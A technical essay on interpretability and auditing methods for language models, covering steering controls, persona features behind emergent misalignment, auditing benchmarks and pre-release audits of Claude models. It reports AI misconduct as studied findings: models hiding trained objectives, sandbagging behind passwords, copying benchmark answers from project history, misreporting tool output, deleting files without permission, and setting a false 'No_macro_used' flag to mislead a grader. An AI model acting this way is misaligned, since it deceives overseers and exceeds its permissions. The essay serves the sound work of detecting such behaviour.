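An open description is less circular than an activation oracle's answer because nobody has to choose a question first. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an early version of Opus 4.6 that answered an English message in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began, and the researchers doubt they would have thought of a question that revealed this. A question can also prompt a false answer. An oracle asked about Russian can guess from the question that the model's activations represent Russian, but an NLA gets no such hint. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question changed scores by up to ten percentage points.

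An open description can mention anything, but someone still has to decide which descriptions matter. Fifty descriptions of 500 tokens each come to 25,000 tokens per transcript, so a person could read them for a few suspicious transcripts but not for a million. In the evaluation-awareness tests, a grader read the descriptions using a rubric that specified what to look for. If a description had mentioned a plan to sabotage the user's code, the grader would have had no reason to flag it. With a broader rubric, such as "anything that suggests harmful intent", the grader might catch that plan, but it would probably also flag many descriptions of crime novels and security manuals. The any-of-50 rule would add to these errors, because a single wrongly flagged description is enough to flag the whole transcript.

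The verbaliser must also be able to express the danger. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a model with a backdoor may be unable to put its trigger into words even when other methods can detect it. The verbaliser is a copy of the model under study, so it may have the same limitation. Like a labeller, it may also describe an unfamiliar strategy as the nearest familiar theme, because it learned to write from Claude's summaries of ordinary text. A grader that read only the description could not tell the two apart.

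## Confirmation by steering and ablation

To find out what a feature does, researchers strengthen or remove it while the model is running and check how the model's behaviour changes. A label, a probe score or a plain-text description can suggest that a feature is dangerous, but doesn't show what the feature does.

### The two operations

Let $a$ be an activation and $d$ a direction of length 1. Steering adds a multiple of the direction, usually at every token:

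$$a' = a + \alpha d$$

A positive strength $\alpha$ pushes the activation along the direction, and a negative one pushes it the other way. Ablation subtracts the activation's projection on the direction:

$$a' = a - (a\cdot d)\,d$$

If the activation is (3, 4) and the direction is (1, 0), steering with a strength of 2 gives (5, 4) and ablation gives (0, 4). Zero may be an unusual value for the model, so researchers often replace the projection with its average over many prompts, which they call mean ablation. With an SAE, they can also set a feature's activity $f_i$ to zero. This subtracts $f_i d_i$ from the activation, so it changes nothing where the feature was inactive.

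Steering tests whether a direction can produce a behaviour. Ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on that direction, at least on the prompts tried.

Steering and ablation are the closest substitute for a crash because they result in behaviour that others can reproduce. An investigator can publish the direction, the strength and the prompts, and anyone with the model's weights can repeat the experiment without accepting the investigator's view of what the feature means.

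A fuzzer's crash comes from an input that somebody could send to the program, whereas steering is more like stopping the program in a debugger and overwriting a variable. Almost any program will misbehave if a tester overwrites enough of its memory, so that alone is not evidence of a bug.

### Controls

A steering experiment therefore needs something to compare its result with. A sound procedure has five steps:

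1. Choose prompts that played no part in finding the feature.
2. Collect responses from the unaltered model, from the model steered with the feature, and from the model steered with random directions of the same length.
3. Repeat this at several strengths, and record how often the responses stop making sense.
4. Shuffle the responses and give them to a judge who does not know which condition produced each one.
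5. Count the feature as confirmed only if it changes behaviour clearly more than the random directions do, at a strength where the model is still coherent.

"Random" can mean several things. *SteerCheck* (2026), a method for auditing claims about steering, compares a direction with three alternatives:

- a direction drawn from the whole of activation space;
- a direction drawn from within the eight along which the activations vary most;
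- a direction made from the same data as the original. If researchers computed the original by averaging the differences between paired prompts, they flip the sign of each difference at random before averaging.

A direction from the whole space may be too weak a control, since the model's activations might hardly vary along it. The sign-flipped version is in principle stricter, because it keeps everything about the original except the consistent contrast between the two sides of each pair. But it may still point partly the same way as the original, which makes a small difference between their effects hard to interpret.

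The number of random directions also matters. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five, each scaled to the length of the steering vector, and measures the vector's effect relative to theirs. Five give a fair idea of the typical effect of a random direction, but they are too few to judge a single feature by rank, because a feature that beat all five would still have a p-value of 1/6. If the feature was the best of 1,000 candidates, the proper comparison is with the best of 1,000 random directions, which could have a much larger effect than the average one.

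In the same paper, the vector's average standardised effect was about 4.9 with the original answer format and almost zero with a reversed one. An investigator who tried only the original format could easily overestimate what the vector does.

### Searches that start from a perturbation

A fuzzer changes its inputs more or less blindly and watches what happens. Researchers have tried something similar with activations, without choosing a feature first. A method from 2024 learns a vector $\theta$ to add at an early layer. Among vectors of a fixed length $R$, it looks for one that changes the activations $Z_t$ at a later layer as much as possible. In its simplest form, it solves

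$$\max_{\lVert\theta\rVert = R}\ \sum_t \lVert Z_t(\theta) - Z_t(0)\rVert^2.$$

Different random starting points lead to different vectors. If $R$ is too small, the vector has little effect, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. At values in between, most of the 32 vectors learned from one prompt only reworded the model's reply, but a few changed it in a coherent way. One made the model answer as if the user were playing Dungeons & Dragons. Random vectors of the same length usually only reworded the reply. The method also brought out hidden behaviours that researchers had planted in a model.

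The formula has no term for danger, so this search is hardly circular. It becomes circular again when someone reads the replies and decides which are worrying.

Other experiments add random noise to the model's activations. In one, Qwen2.5-7B was given example maths questions in which a small square marked the correct option, then a new question in which the square marked a wrong one. The model usually followed the square but did not mention it when asked to explain its choice. With noise, it mentioned the square more often, and the learned vectors raised the rate further. The model never mentioned a square when the examples contained none, so the noise was not simply making it talk about squares.

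Longer behaviours were harder to bring out. The same researcher added noise to a model that solved difficult maths problems only when the prompt contained a password. The noise did not help at the sampling setting that testers normally use, but the best of 100 noise vectors helped a little when sampling was more random. An improved version of the learned vectors did better on another password-locked model, raising its score on a set of maths problems from 3% to 23%.

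In all these tests, the experimenters knew what the model was hiding and could check for it. Without that knowledge, it would be unclear whether a strange reply from a perturbed model revealed a hidden tendency or just resulted from the perturbation. Steered models also sometimes admit to faults they do not have.

### From two million features to ten

OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment shows what steering can add to a search. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about a single subject, such as car maintenance. When a user then asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model's suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. They looked for the cause with an SAE of 2.1 million features:

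1. Run GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that can bring out the bad behaviour, and measure how much each feature's average activity rises.
2. Keep the 1,000 features that rise the most.
3. Steer the original GPT-4o with each of them at one fixed strength, and have a language model grade the responses for misalignment.
4. For the features with the strongest effects, find the strength that works best while no more than 10% of responses are incoherent.
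5. Steer the fine-tuned models the opposite way, to see whether they become less misaligned.

Ten features remained. The strongest was most active on the speech of morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several others were about sarcasm. The rest included features for understatement, scathing reviews and first-person narrative, which someone searching the labels for danger would probably have skipped.

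Comparing the two models narrowed the search from 2.1 million features to 1,000. Steering GPT-4o with all 2.1 million would have taken over 92 million responses, even with only one per prompt. Steering then reduced the 1,000, too many to study closely, to a list of 10 that a person could read in a few minutes. We don't know how many of the 990 rejected features also contribute to the behaviour, so the test has no measured recall.

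The toxic persona feature also served as an early warning. When only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, the feature was already more active, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. With more bad data, the score rose too. The feature also became more active in another model after it learned to cheat on coding problems. That model scored 0% on the same test but had become more deceptive in other ways. This is modest evidence that a feature found through one threat can help reveal another.

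Wang and colleagues admit that their case was easy because they already knew about the misbehaviour, had prompts that produced it, and could rely on a language model to recognise it. When they repeated the first step with the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. They do not know how the steering step would work without a known behaviour to grade.

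Outsiders cannot rerun this exact experiment because GPT-4o's weights are not public, but they can apply the method to open models. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* describes a version for Llama-3.1-8B that needs little compute. It steers the model with a feature and measures the change in the probability of a bad answer to two-option questions, such as whether to return a lost wallet. It then tests a smaller set of features on open-ended responses. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) steers models including Gemma 2 9B in both directions, with the same 10% limit on incoherence.

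### Choosing which features to steer

The features whose activity changes most need not be the ones that cause the behaviour. In a follow-up, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, chose features by estimating the effect of ablating them. Let $L$ be the model's loss on a response, which is higher when the model finds the response less likely, and let $g_t$ be the gradient of $L$ with respect to the activation $a_t$. The estimated rise in loss from mean-ablating feature $i$ at token $t$ is

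$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t\cdot d_i)\,\bigl((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\bigr),$$

where $\bar a$ is the average activation. One backward pass through the model gives $g_t$, and the estimate for every feature then takes only simple arithmetic. Actually ablating two million features would take two million runs.

They applied this to 35 pairs of responses from one misaligned model, each pair containing a good and a bad answer to the same prompt. They picked the 100 features whose estimates differed most between good and bad answers. Steering changed the behaviour for more of these features than for the 100 chosen by change in activity, and the average effect was larger. This method does not need an earlier version of the model for comparison, but it does need examples of the bad behaviour, which makes it more circular than comparing two models.

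A list of features that became more active can also leave out the most useful one. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a feature whose activity fell more than any other's in misaligned models. It seems to represent a helpful assistant persona. Restoring its activity brought misalignment below 1%, the strongest corrective effect of any feature in the study.

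### An effect is not a meaning

Dupre la Tour and Mossing also studied a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. The top feature was the same as for the misaligned model. In steering tests, it raised misalignment by 53% and undue endorsement by 40%, more than any other feature they tried. It was most active on long, heated political arguments, and steering with it made the model's writing aggressive and extreme.

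This feature may be a common cause of both problems, or it may make a model so extreme that it would fail almost any test of good conduct. An investigator could tell these apart by checking whether the feature also worsens behaviour unrelated to either problem.

Similar doubts apply to any feature confirmed only by steering. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that steering in random directions can make a model give harmful answers, and that steering with harmless-looking features does so about as often. A steering effect alone therefore does not show what a feature does.

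### Features that match a concept but do nothing

The opposite error is to trust a feature because it points in the right direction, even though it is never active when the concept is present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested for this in a toy model small enough that the correct directions were known. An SAE feature counted as a match for a concept if the cosine between their directions was at least 0.9. In a well-trained SAE, all 22 concepts had a match, but 2 of the matching features (9%) were never active when their concept was present. In a poorly trained SAE, this was true of 3 of the 18 matches.

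The paper's headline figure of 77% is much higher. It comes from an earlier run in which 17 of 22 features in the poor SAE were inactive, but few of that SAE's features met the 0.9 standard. In a small test on GPT-2, with the standard lowered to 0.5, one of seven matching features was inactive.

The inactive features in the good SAE arose because the toy model had stored two concepts in opposite directions on one axis, and the SAE had learned a single feature for that axis. SAE features can't have negative activity, so the feature responded to only one of the concepts. When the other concept was present, the feature was already zero, so setting it to zero had no effect. But steering backwards along the feature's direction produced that other concept strongly and with few side effects.

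An investigator who only ablated this feature would wrongly dismiss it. Subtracting the whole projection would have avoided that mistake, because it removes negative values too. An investigator who only steered with the feature might install it as a monitor that never goes off. Bal recommends testing a feature the way somebody plans to use it, and repeating the test whenever the SAE is retrained.

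### Correlation and intervention

Most features have some influence on a model's behaviour but don't determine it. Discovery scores, such as the correlation between a feature's activity and a behaviour, poorly predict how much influence a feature has. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example from Gemma-2-9B, which completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9% of the time. Ablating the feature with the best discovery score hardly changed this figure, but ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%.

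A score computed only from ordinary prompts provably cannot determine how a model will respond to every intervention. Ordinary prompts show how the model responds to the activations they produce. An intervention can move an activation in a direction that none of those prompts covers, and two models that agree on every ordinary prompt may respond to it in opposite ways.

Across four models, Guo and colleagues compared two ways of predicting an intervention's effect. One used a linear probe fitted to ordinary activity, and the other used gradients, much like Dupre la Tour and Mossing's estimate. For single-feature ablations that had any effect, the gradients predicted its direction correctly in 91–97% of cases and the probes in only 17–35%. The probes scored below 50% partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. They read only the last token of each prompt and often predicted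 no change for features that were active earlier.

Gradients accurately predict the effect of steering only when the change is modest. Their predictions matched the effects of small steps almost exactly, and still had the right sign for nearly all features when the step was as large as the feature's highest recorded activity. At five times that level, most predictions were off by more than half of the actual effect. Steering this strong is therefore weak evidence of what the feature does at its normal strength.

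### Ablation rankings

Researchers could skip the predictions and rank features by the damage that ablation actually does. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) describes a different problem with this approach. In the middle layers of many models, a few activation values are enormous, and a single direction accounts for 70–99.9% of the variance. An SAE can rebuild this large component from several features whose other parts cancel out. To reconstruct (100, 0), for example, it might add (50, 10) and (50, −10). Removing the first leaves (50, −10), which contains a −10 that the model never produced. This worsens the model's predictions, which makes the feature look important.

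The features an SAE uses for this depend on its random seed. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 features whose ablation did the most damage had no counterpart in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. An investigator who started from the top of the ranking would therefore spend most of their time on features specific to one training run.

Delisle and Tan's remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that reappeared in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The two Gemma models they tested didn't need this, because most of their top features already reappeared without it.

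### Steering against evaluation awareness

Anthropic has used steering to check whether a model behaves well only because it suspects a test. For the *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 4.6, it computed four directions from pairs of prompts. One pair contrasted an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" with one simply having a conversation, and another contrasted a fictional scenario with a real one. Anthropic subtracted each direction from the model's activations at a tenth of their typical size, which was about the highest strength that didn't produce strange output. The controls were directions from pairs unrelated to safety, such as a train arriving at or leaving a station.

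Subtracting the testing-versus-conversation direction made Claude less likely to mention that it was being tested and moderately increased misaligned behaviour in automated audits. The largest increases were in cooperation with human misuse and with harmful system prompts. The other three directions and the controls had much smaller effects. On tests of blackmail, framing someone for a crime and sabotaging research, misbehaviour stayed near zero whichever direction was subtracted. Flattery and deception of users also stayed near zero.

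The controls make it unlikely that the increase was just damage from steering. But three other directions that were supposed to capture evaluation awareness had much smaller effects, so a direction's name doesn't reliably predict what steering with it will do. The near-zero results are also less reassuring than they look, because in the blackmail test an activation oracle still found signs of unspoken awareness at a fairly high rate after steering, so Claude may have still suspected a test.

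Anthropic offers two interpretations of the increase in cooperation with misuse, and the steering experiment is consistent with both. Claude may be more willing to help with misuse in deployment than its tests suggest. Or checking whether a request is a test may be part of how Claude recognises suspicious requests, in which case it would also do this with real users and the test results would hold.

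*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) supports some caution about the first reading. It steered a model away from evaluation awareness on harmful agent tasks. The share of responses that mentioned a test fell from 14% to 11%, and refusals fell from 31% to 23%. Altering selected neurons instead reduced mentions of a test much further, at a similar refusal rate. The drop in awareness therefore does not fully explain the drop in refusals, and the steering direction may affect refusals separately.

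*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that steering towards awareness made three open models mention tests more often, though by different amounts. Steering away from it did not consistently reduce these mentions, largely because most of the models hardly ever made them without steering.

### What behaviour cannot settle

Even in a well-controlled experiment, somebody has to decide whether the new behaviour is bad. Wang and colleagues' grader checked for malicious intent to harm or control people and for encouragement of illegal or unethical acts. They did not count a model as misaligned if it merely expressed a wish for more power, so a feature that produced only such wishes would have failed the steering test and dropped off the list.

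This is still less circular than a deception probe. The judge has to recognise harm in a response, which is easier than describing in advance what a harmful plan looks like inside a model. With a broad rubric, the judge could catch many plans nobody had foreseen, provided they led to something visibly wrong.

Steering a dangerous feature may not change the model's behaviour on the prompts that the investigator tries. Suppose a feature represents the belief that nobody will check the model's work. Strengthening it might change nothing in an answer about hangovers, but a great deal when the model has access to a company's accounts. Steering can sometimes replace a missing trigger, as when learned vectors brought out planted backdoors, but it can't supply the situation in which the behaviour would matter. Small tests can also miss rare effects. If steering made a model do something harmful in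 1% of its responses, a test of 44 responses would have only about a 36% chance of catching it.

Two models can also behave alike for different reasons. If every professor in a set of biographies is a man and every nurse is a woman, a classifier that detects profession and one that detects gender will give the same answers. Researchers trained a classifier on such a set, using the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. On a balanced set, where gender did not predict profession, the classifier's answers matched gender 87% of the time and profession 62% of the time.

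The researchers found the fault without the balanced set. They listed the 67 SAE features that most affected the classifier's answers, looked at when each was active, and judged 55 of them to be about gender. Ablating those 55 raised the classifier's accuracy for profession to 89%. The researchers needed to know what the classifier was supposed to detect, but they didn't need an example of a wrong answer. Specifying what a classifier should detect is different from specifying a concept of danger, and could expose faults that nobody had thought of.

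It worked because people can easily tell a feature for gender from one for profession. Suppose one model reports what is true and another reports what well-informed people believe. Their features would be active on nearly the same passages. Ablating them would affect the answers differently only where well-informed people are wrong, and no human judge could say which answers to those questions were right.

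## Tests in which the investigator does not know what to find

Experimenters who know what a model is hiding can choose their prompts, features and grading rubrics to suit. An auditing game removes this advantage. One team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and a second team tries to identify the behaviour without knowing what it is.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game in 2025. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. According to the fictional study, all reward models share 52 odd preferences, such as liking chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four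 human teams uncovered the hidden objective. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that success depended on access to the training data, where investigators could find documents revealing the objective. The game is therefore a weak test of methods that read a model's internals.

A human team can play each game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Researchers have therefore started using AI agents as investigators. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that found 7 of 10 planted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel.

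### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a benchmark of 56 models to compare the tools such an agent might use. Each is a copy of Llama 3.3 70B trained to play a fictional model called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost any conversation, while others are narrow, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained two models on 3,000 example conversations and two on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained all the models not to confess, using a milder method for half and a stricter one for the rest.

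The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could always chat with the target model. In most conditions it also had one of 12 additional tools:

- three ways of getting text outside a normal chat, which are to force the opening words of the model's reply, to have it write the user's message, or to have it continue a piece of raw text;
- the same three with a helper model that writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time;
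- records of conversations from Petri, an automated auditor that puts the model through set scenarios;
- five tools that use the model's internals, namely SAE features, an activation oracle, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer into likely next words.

After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent had to submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if a language model judged at least one guess correct. Each tool had 896 runs, 16 per model.

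| Tool added to chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text, with helper | 58.0% |
| User's message, with helper | 53.2% |
| Forced opening, with helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. The five tools that do helped only on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. They averaged 46.9% on these models, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stricter training, they averaged between 3 and 4 points below chat. No tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points on the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stricter training. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size in 224 runs.

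This comparison isn't entirely fair to the tools that read activations. The SAE, the activation oracle and the logit lens ran on 50 fixed, generic prompts, and the agent could not apply them to its own conversations. If the agent had noticed an oddly warm reply about Russia, it could not have checked which features were active at that moment. The helper tools, by contrast, returned up to 100 new responses per call, and none of that text counted towards the agent's limit of 25,000 tokens.

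### When SAE features helped

SAEs made little difference on average, but they helped with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user brought up specific legislation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, and in 8 with a list of SAE features. The list included features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which led the agent to question the model about AI policy until the bias showed. On the same model, an activation oracle raised the figure to 14, and two of the helper tools raised it to 15.

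If SAEs had no effect, a gain as large as the one from 1 to 8 would occur less than 1% of the time. But the example was chosen from 56 models, so the chance of at least one such gain could be as high as one in three. The agent's use of the regulation features makes luck a less likely explanation. However, this was one of the 12 models on which Sheshadri and colleagues had tuned their tools, including the filter that selects which SAE features the agent sees.

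### Why good evidence goes unused

Tools often returned evidence that would have identified the behaviour, but the agent failed to benefit from it. Sometimes it hardly used the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it, although the helper version of that tool was the best of all.

Other tools distracted the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents that had only chat. Half of the runs with Petri tested ideas taken from it, such as self-preservation, which agents without it almost never raised. Honesty steering was worse because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, which the agent then spent its effort investigating. When the search budget is limited, such false alarms also reduce recall.

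The agent also failed to interpret useful evidence it already had. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only reproduced the expected test results. The model's SAE features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding. Someone who already knew the behaviour would have recognised the clue. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking evidence against a hypothesis is easy but coming up with the right hypothesis is hard, which is a problem for searches that start without one.

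### The missing clean models

Every AuditBench model has a hidden behaviour, and the agent is told to find it. The agent never has to decide whether anything is wrong, so the benchmark can't measure how often it would report a problem in a harmless model. The benchmark also doesn't penalise wrong guesses, so a run can include nine of them and still succeed. A sanitizer that was wrong about nine crashes in ten would be close to useless.

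One smaller test did include harmless models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person and an auditing agent examined five models together. They identified all three that were trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two benign ones. This is encouraging, but finding no false alarms in two models is consistent with any false-positive rate up to about 78%. The saboteurs also were not trained to conceal what they were doing.

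### Agents with natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied the model from the 2025 game again and got better results from its internals. Their agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, won if it showed that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models. Agents with an NLA could win without access to the training data. Earlier tools had not reliably made this possible. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the reply, and read descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias.

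An SAE trained on similar generic text did not reliably help. For example, it had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, the idea that connected the model's habits. NLAs helped the agent work out what the habits had in common, but did not help it find many more of them.

Unlike the AuditBench agent, this one could choose which conversations to examine, which may explain some of the difference. The designers' knowledge also helped. They read activations from just before the model's midpoint because earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias there. NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned specific biases but not reward models. An investigator without that knowledge might well have chosen the later layer, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it for most of their other NLAs. The designers also added a clause to the grading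 rubric to credit evidence from internals, which the previous rubric had given too little weight. The change is reasonable, but it favours the tool they were testing.

Agents searching the training data did better when they had only the first stage, which contained the invented documents, than when they had all of it. When they had all of it, they mostly searched the later stages, apparently because they expected misbehaviour to start there.

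### Ranking unusual behaviour

In all these tests, somebody had planted the answer. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, instead looked for faults in existing records of AI agents at work, and one of the faults they found was new. Their tool doesn't decide what counts as misbehaviour. It puts unusual actions at the top of a list and leaves the judgement to a person:

1. Split each agent's record into single actions, such as running one command.
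2. Have a language model summarise each action without details of the particular project, so that two agents searching for a function in different programs get nearly the same summary.
3. Place the summaries on a two-dimensional map where similar actions are close together.
4. Compare groups of records, such as those of different models on the same tasks.

For each of $K$ groups, the tool estimates the density $f_g(p)$ of that group's actions around each point $p$ on the map. It then subtracts the average density of the other groups:

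$$\Delta_g(p) = f_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g'\neq g} f_{g'}(p)$$

A high value means that group $g$ does something there that the others rarely do. The list starts with the action with the highest $\Delta_g$. Each later pick maximizes the distance to the nearest action already on the list, multiplied by a weight based on $\Delta_g$, so the reviewer doesn't keep reading near copies. Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona feature in a similar way, by comparing a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, but this method compares what agents did.

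The new fault was in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from a project. The project's history still contained the original code. One model, MiniMax-M2.5, had an unusual cluster of commands for browsing this history, and a reviewer who read them saw that it was copying the answers. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Scores on Commit0 come in steps of one sixteenth, so the model probably went from solving 8 tasks to solving 3. It also took nearly four times as long without the history. Four other models each solved about two fewer tasks after the change, which could partly be chance.

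In this case, unusual behaviour raised the suspicion, and repairing the suspected cause and rerunning the test confirmed it. Programmers investigate crashes in much the same way.

Zhong and colleagues also measured the average number of actions a reviewer would read, up to and including the first real misbehaviour. Two of the three tests used faults that others had already discovered.

| Test | Hodoscope | Without comparing groups | Random order |
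|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench, where agents can pass only by cheating | 4 | 62 | 91 |
| SWE-bench, with later fixes left in the project history | 3 | 4 | 29 |

A reviewer would therefore read at most three harmless actions before a real problem, which is far less work than any search of activations described so far. But these counts assume that the reviewer starts with the right group. If the reviewer had five models, did not know which one was cheating, and took one action from each list in turn, finding a problem ranked third could mean reading up to 15 actions. The method also needs one group to behave differently from the others, so it loses much of its advantage if every model cheats in the same way. A misbehaviour that occurs in a single run may not form a visible cluster.

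The human reviewer matters because language models can miss a fault until somebody describes it. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent reading the project history on SWE-bench, Claude called this routine. It recognised the problem only after they gave it a report of the exploit. Examples can also narrow the range of faults a judge detects. Adding six examples of cheating to the instructions of GPT-5.4-mini, a strong monitor, lowered its recall at a 5% false-positive rate from 86% to 58%, although it helped one weaker model.

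### Suspicions that began with behaviour

Audits before a model's release are the closest thing to a real search, because nobody has planted anything to find. Here too, suspicion usually begins with the model's behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), the company's interpretability team typically finds a worrying transcript first and then looks for the features active in it. Even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them related to syntax or other matters irrelevant to safety.

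Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. Testers could see the switch without special tools, but not its cause. One message mentioned vodka, which might explain an answer in Russian, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the model still answered in Russian when they changed the drink to champagne. Anthropic reports in the model's system card that a feature for Russia was active before the word "vodka" appeared. The plain-text descriptions mentioned Russian well before that answer began, and they gave the same early sign for the other four languages.

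Because the model seemed to be guessing the user's native language from faint cues, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data. Removing them and retraining the model would be a stricter test, but the finding is still strong evidence because the researchers had predicted a specific and unusual error before they found it.

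A second case shows how internals can mislead. Automated tests revealed that Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported a tool's output. In one test, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model said that the tool had returned 491. Features for deception were active, so Anthropic investigated whether the model meant to deceive. It traced which features had influenced the answer and found that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, which influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. The deception features became active only after the false report, as if the model had noticed the discrepancy too late. An alarm based on those features would have caught the false report but wrongly attributed it to deception.

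For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic started from coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files it had not been asked to delete. It replayed the sessions from just before the destructive step while steering the model with a range of emotions, personality traits and SAE features. Steering towards "peaceful" and "relaxed", which someone searching a list of labels for danger would probably overlook, made destructive actions more common. Steering towards frustration or paranoia made them rarer, apparently because the model then stopped to think more often.

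In the same investigation, strengthening a feature for unsafe and risky code made the model less likely to search for passwords it had no right to use, and it refused the task instead. A tester who expected the feature to cause dangerous behaviour might have dismissed it.

### Suspicions that began with internals

In other cases, Anthropic looked at the activations first. During the training of Opus 4.6, it monitored features related to being tested. One class of features was active for a genuine reason in about 1 in 1,000 transcripts. Reading those transcripts showed which training tasks made the model suspicious. Some were broken, such as one with an empty database and another that required a proof of a false theorem. The model had usually written down its suspicion, so searching the text might have found many of the same cases.

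Anthropic extended this monitoring for Mythos Preview. It listed concepts such as deception, cheating on tasks, unsafe behaviour and distress, found SAE features for each, and added other features that had stood out in earlier investigations. It flagged a training transcript if a feature's highest activity was in the top 1% of a reference set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded those where the feature was active for a harmless reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing fiction. People reviewed the most concerning groups.

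In the first step, each feature would flag about 1% of ordinary transcripts, and using many features multiplies these false alarms, much as the any-of-50 rule did for NLA descriptions. Almost all of the precision must therefore come from Claude's sorting and the human review. Anthropic gives examples of what the process found but doesn't say how many groups turned out to be harmless, so the precision of the process is unknown.

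One of the examples resembles the discoveries that fuzzing makes. A feature for guilt and shame was active while the model emptied some files it was supposed to delete. The model did this because a bug in the training task had left it without a tool for deleting files. Anthropic had chosen the concepts in advance, so the search was circular, but nobody had anticipated the missing tool. Reading the transcript was enough to confirm that the tool was missing.

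Comparing versions of a model depends less on knowing in advance what to look for. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic looked at the SAE features whose activity rose or fell most between stages of training. Features for science-fiction AIs became less active on tests of misbehaviour, and features for factual accuracy became more active on tests of honesty. Anthropic saw nothing especially concerning. The same comparison for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had shown a large rise in the activity of features for evaluation awareness on alignment tests, so the method can find something important.

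It also produces findings that are hard to interpret. A feature for spiritual and metaphysical content became much more active across many of Opus 4.6's tests, but in behavioural audits the finished model showed less spiritual behaviour than its predecessor, Opus 4.5. These are different comparisons, so they don't contradict each other, but the rise has no obvious counterpart in the model's behaviour.

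### The false "no macro used" flag

The most suggestive case involves both kinds of evidence. An early version of Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros, which are small programs that automate steps. It used one anyway, and its script began by setting a variable called "No_macro_used" to true, which the rest of the script never used. Anyone who reads the script can see the false statement, but the model gave no reason for it. A reason appeared in NLA descriptions, which referred to the line as a "compliance marker" and a trick to mislead whatever would grade the work.

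Anthropic did not test whether these thoughts about a grader affected what the model wrote. In a second transcript, the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify, and the NLA descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of the tokens. SAE features suggested that the model knew it was breaking a rule, but none indicated awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusts the NLA here because the theme recurred so often, and suspects that the SAE was too small to have learned the relevant feature. That may be right, but NLA descriptions often contain false claims, and without agreement from the SAE, it remains unconfirmed that the model was thinking about a grader.

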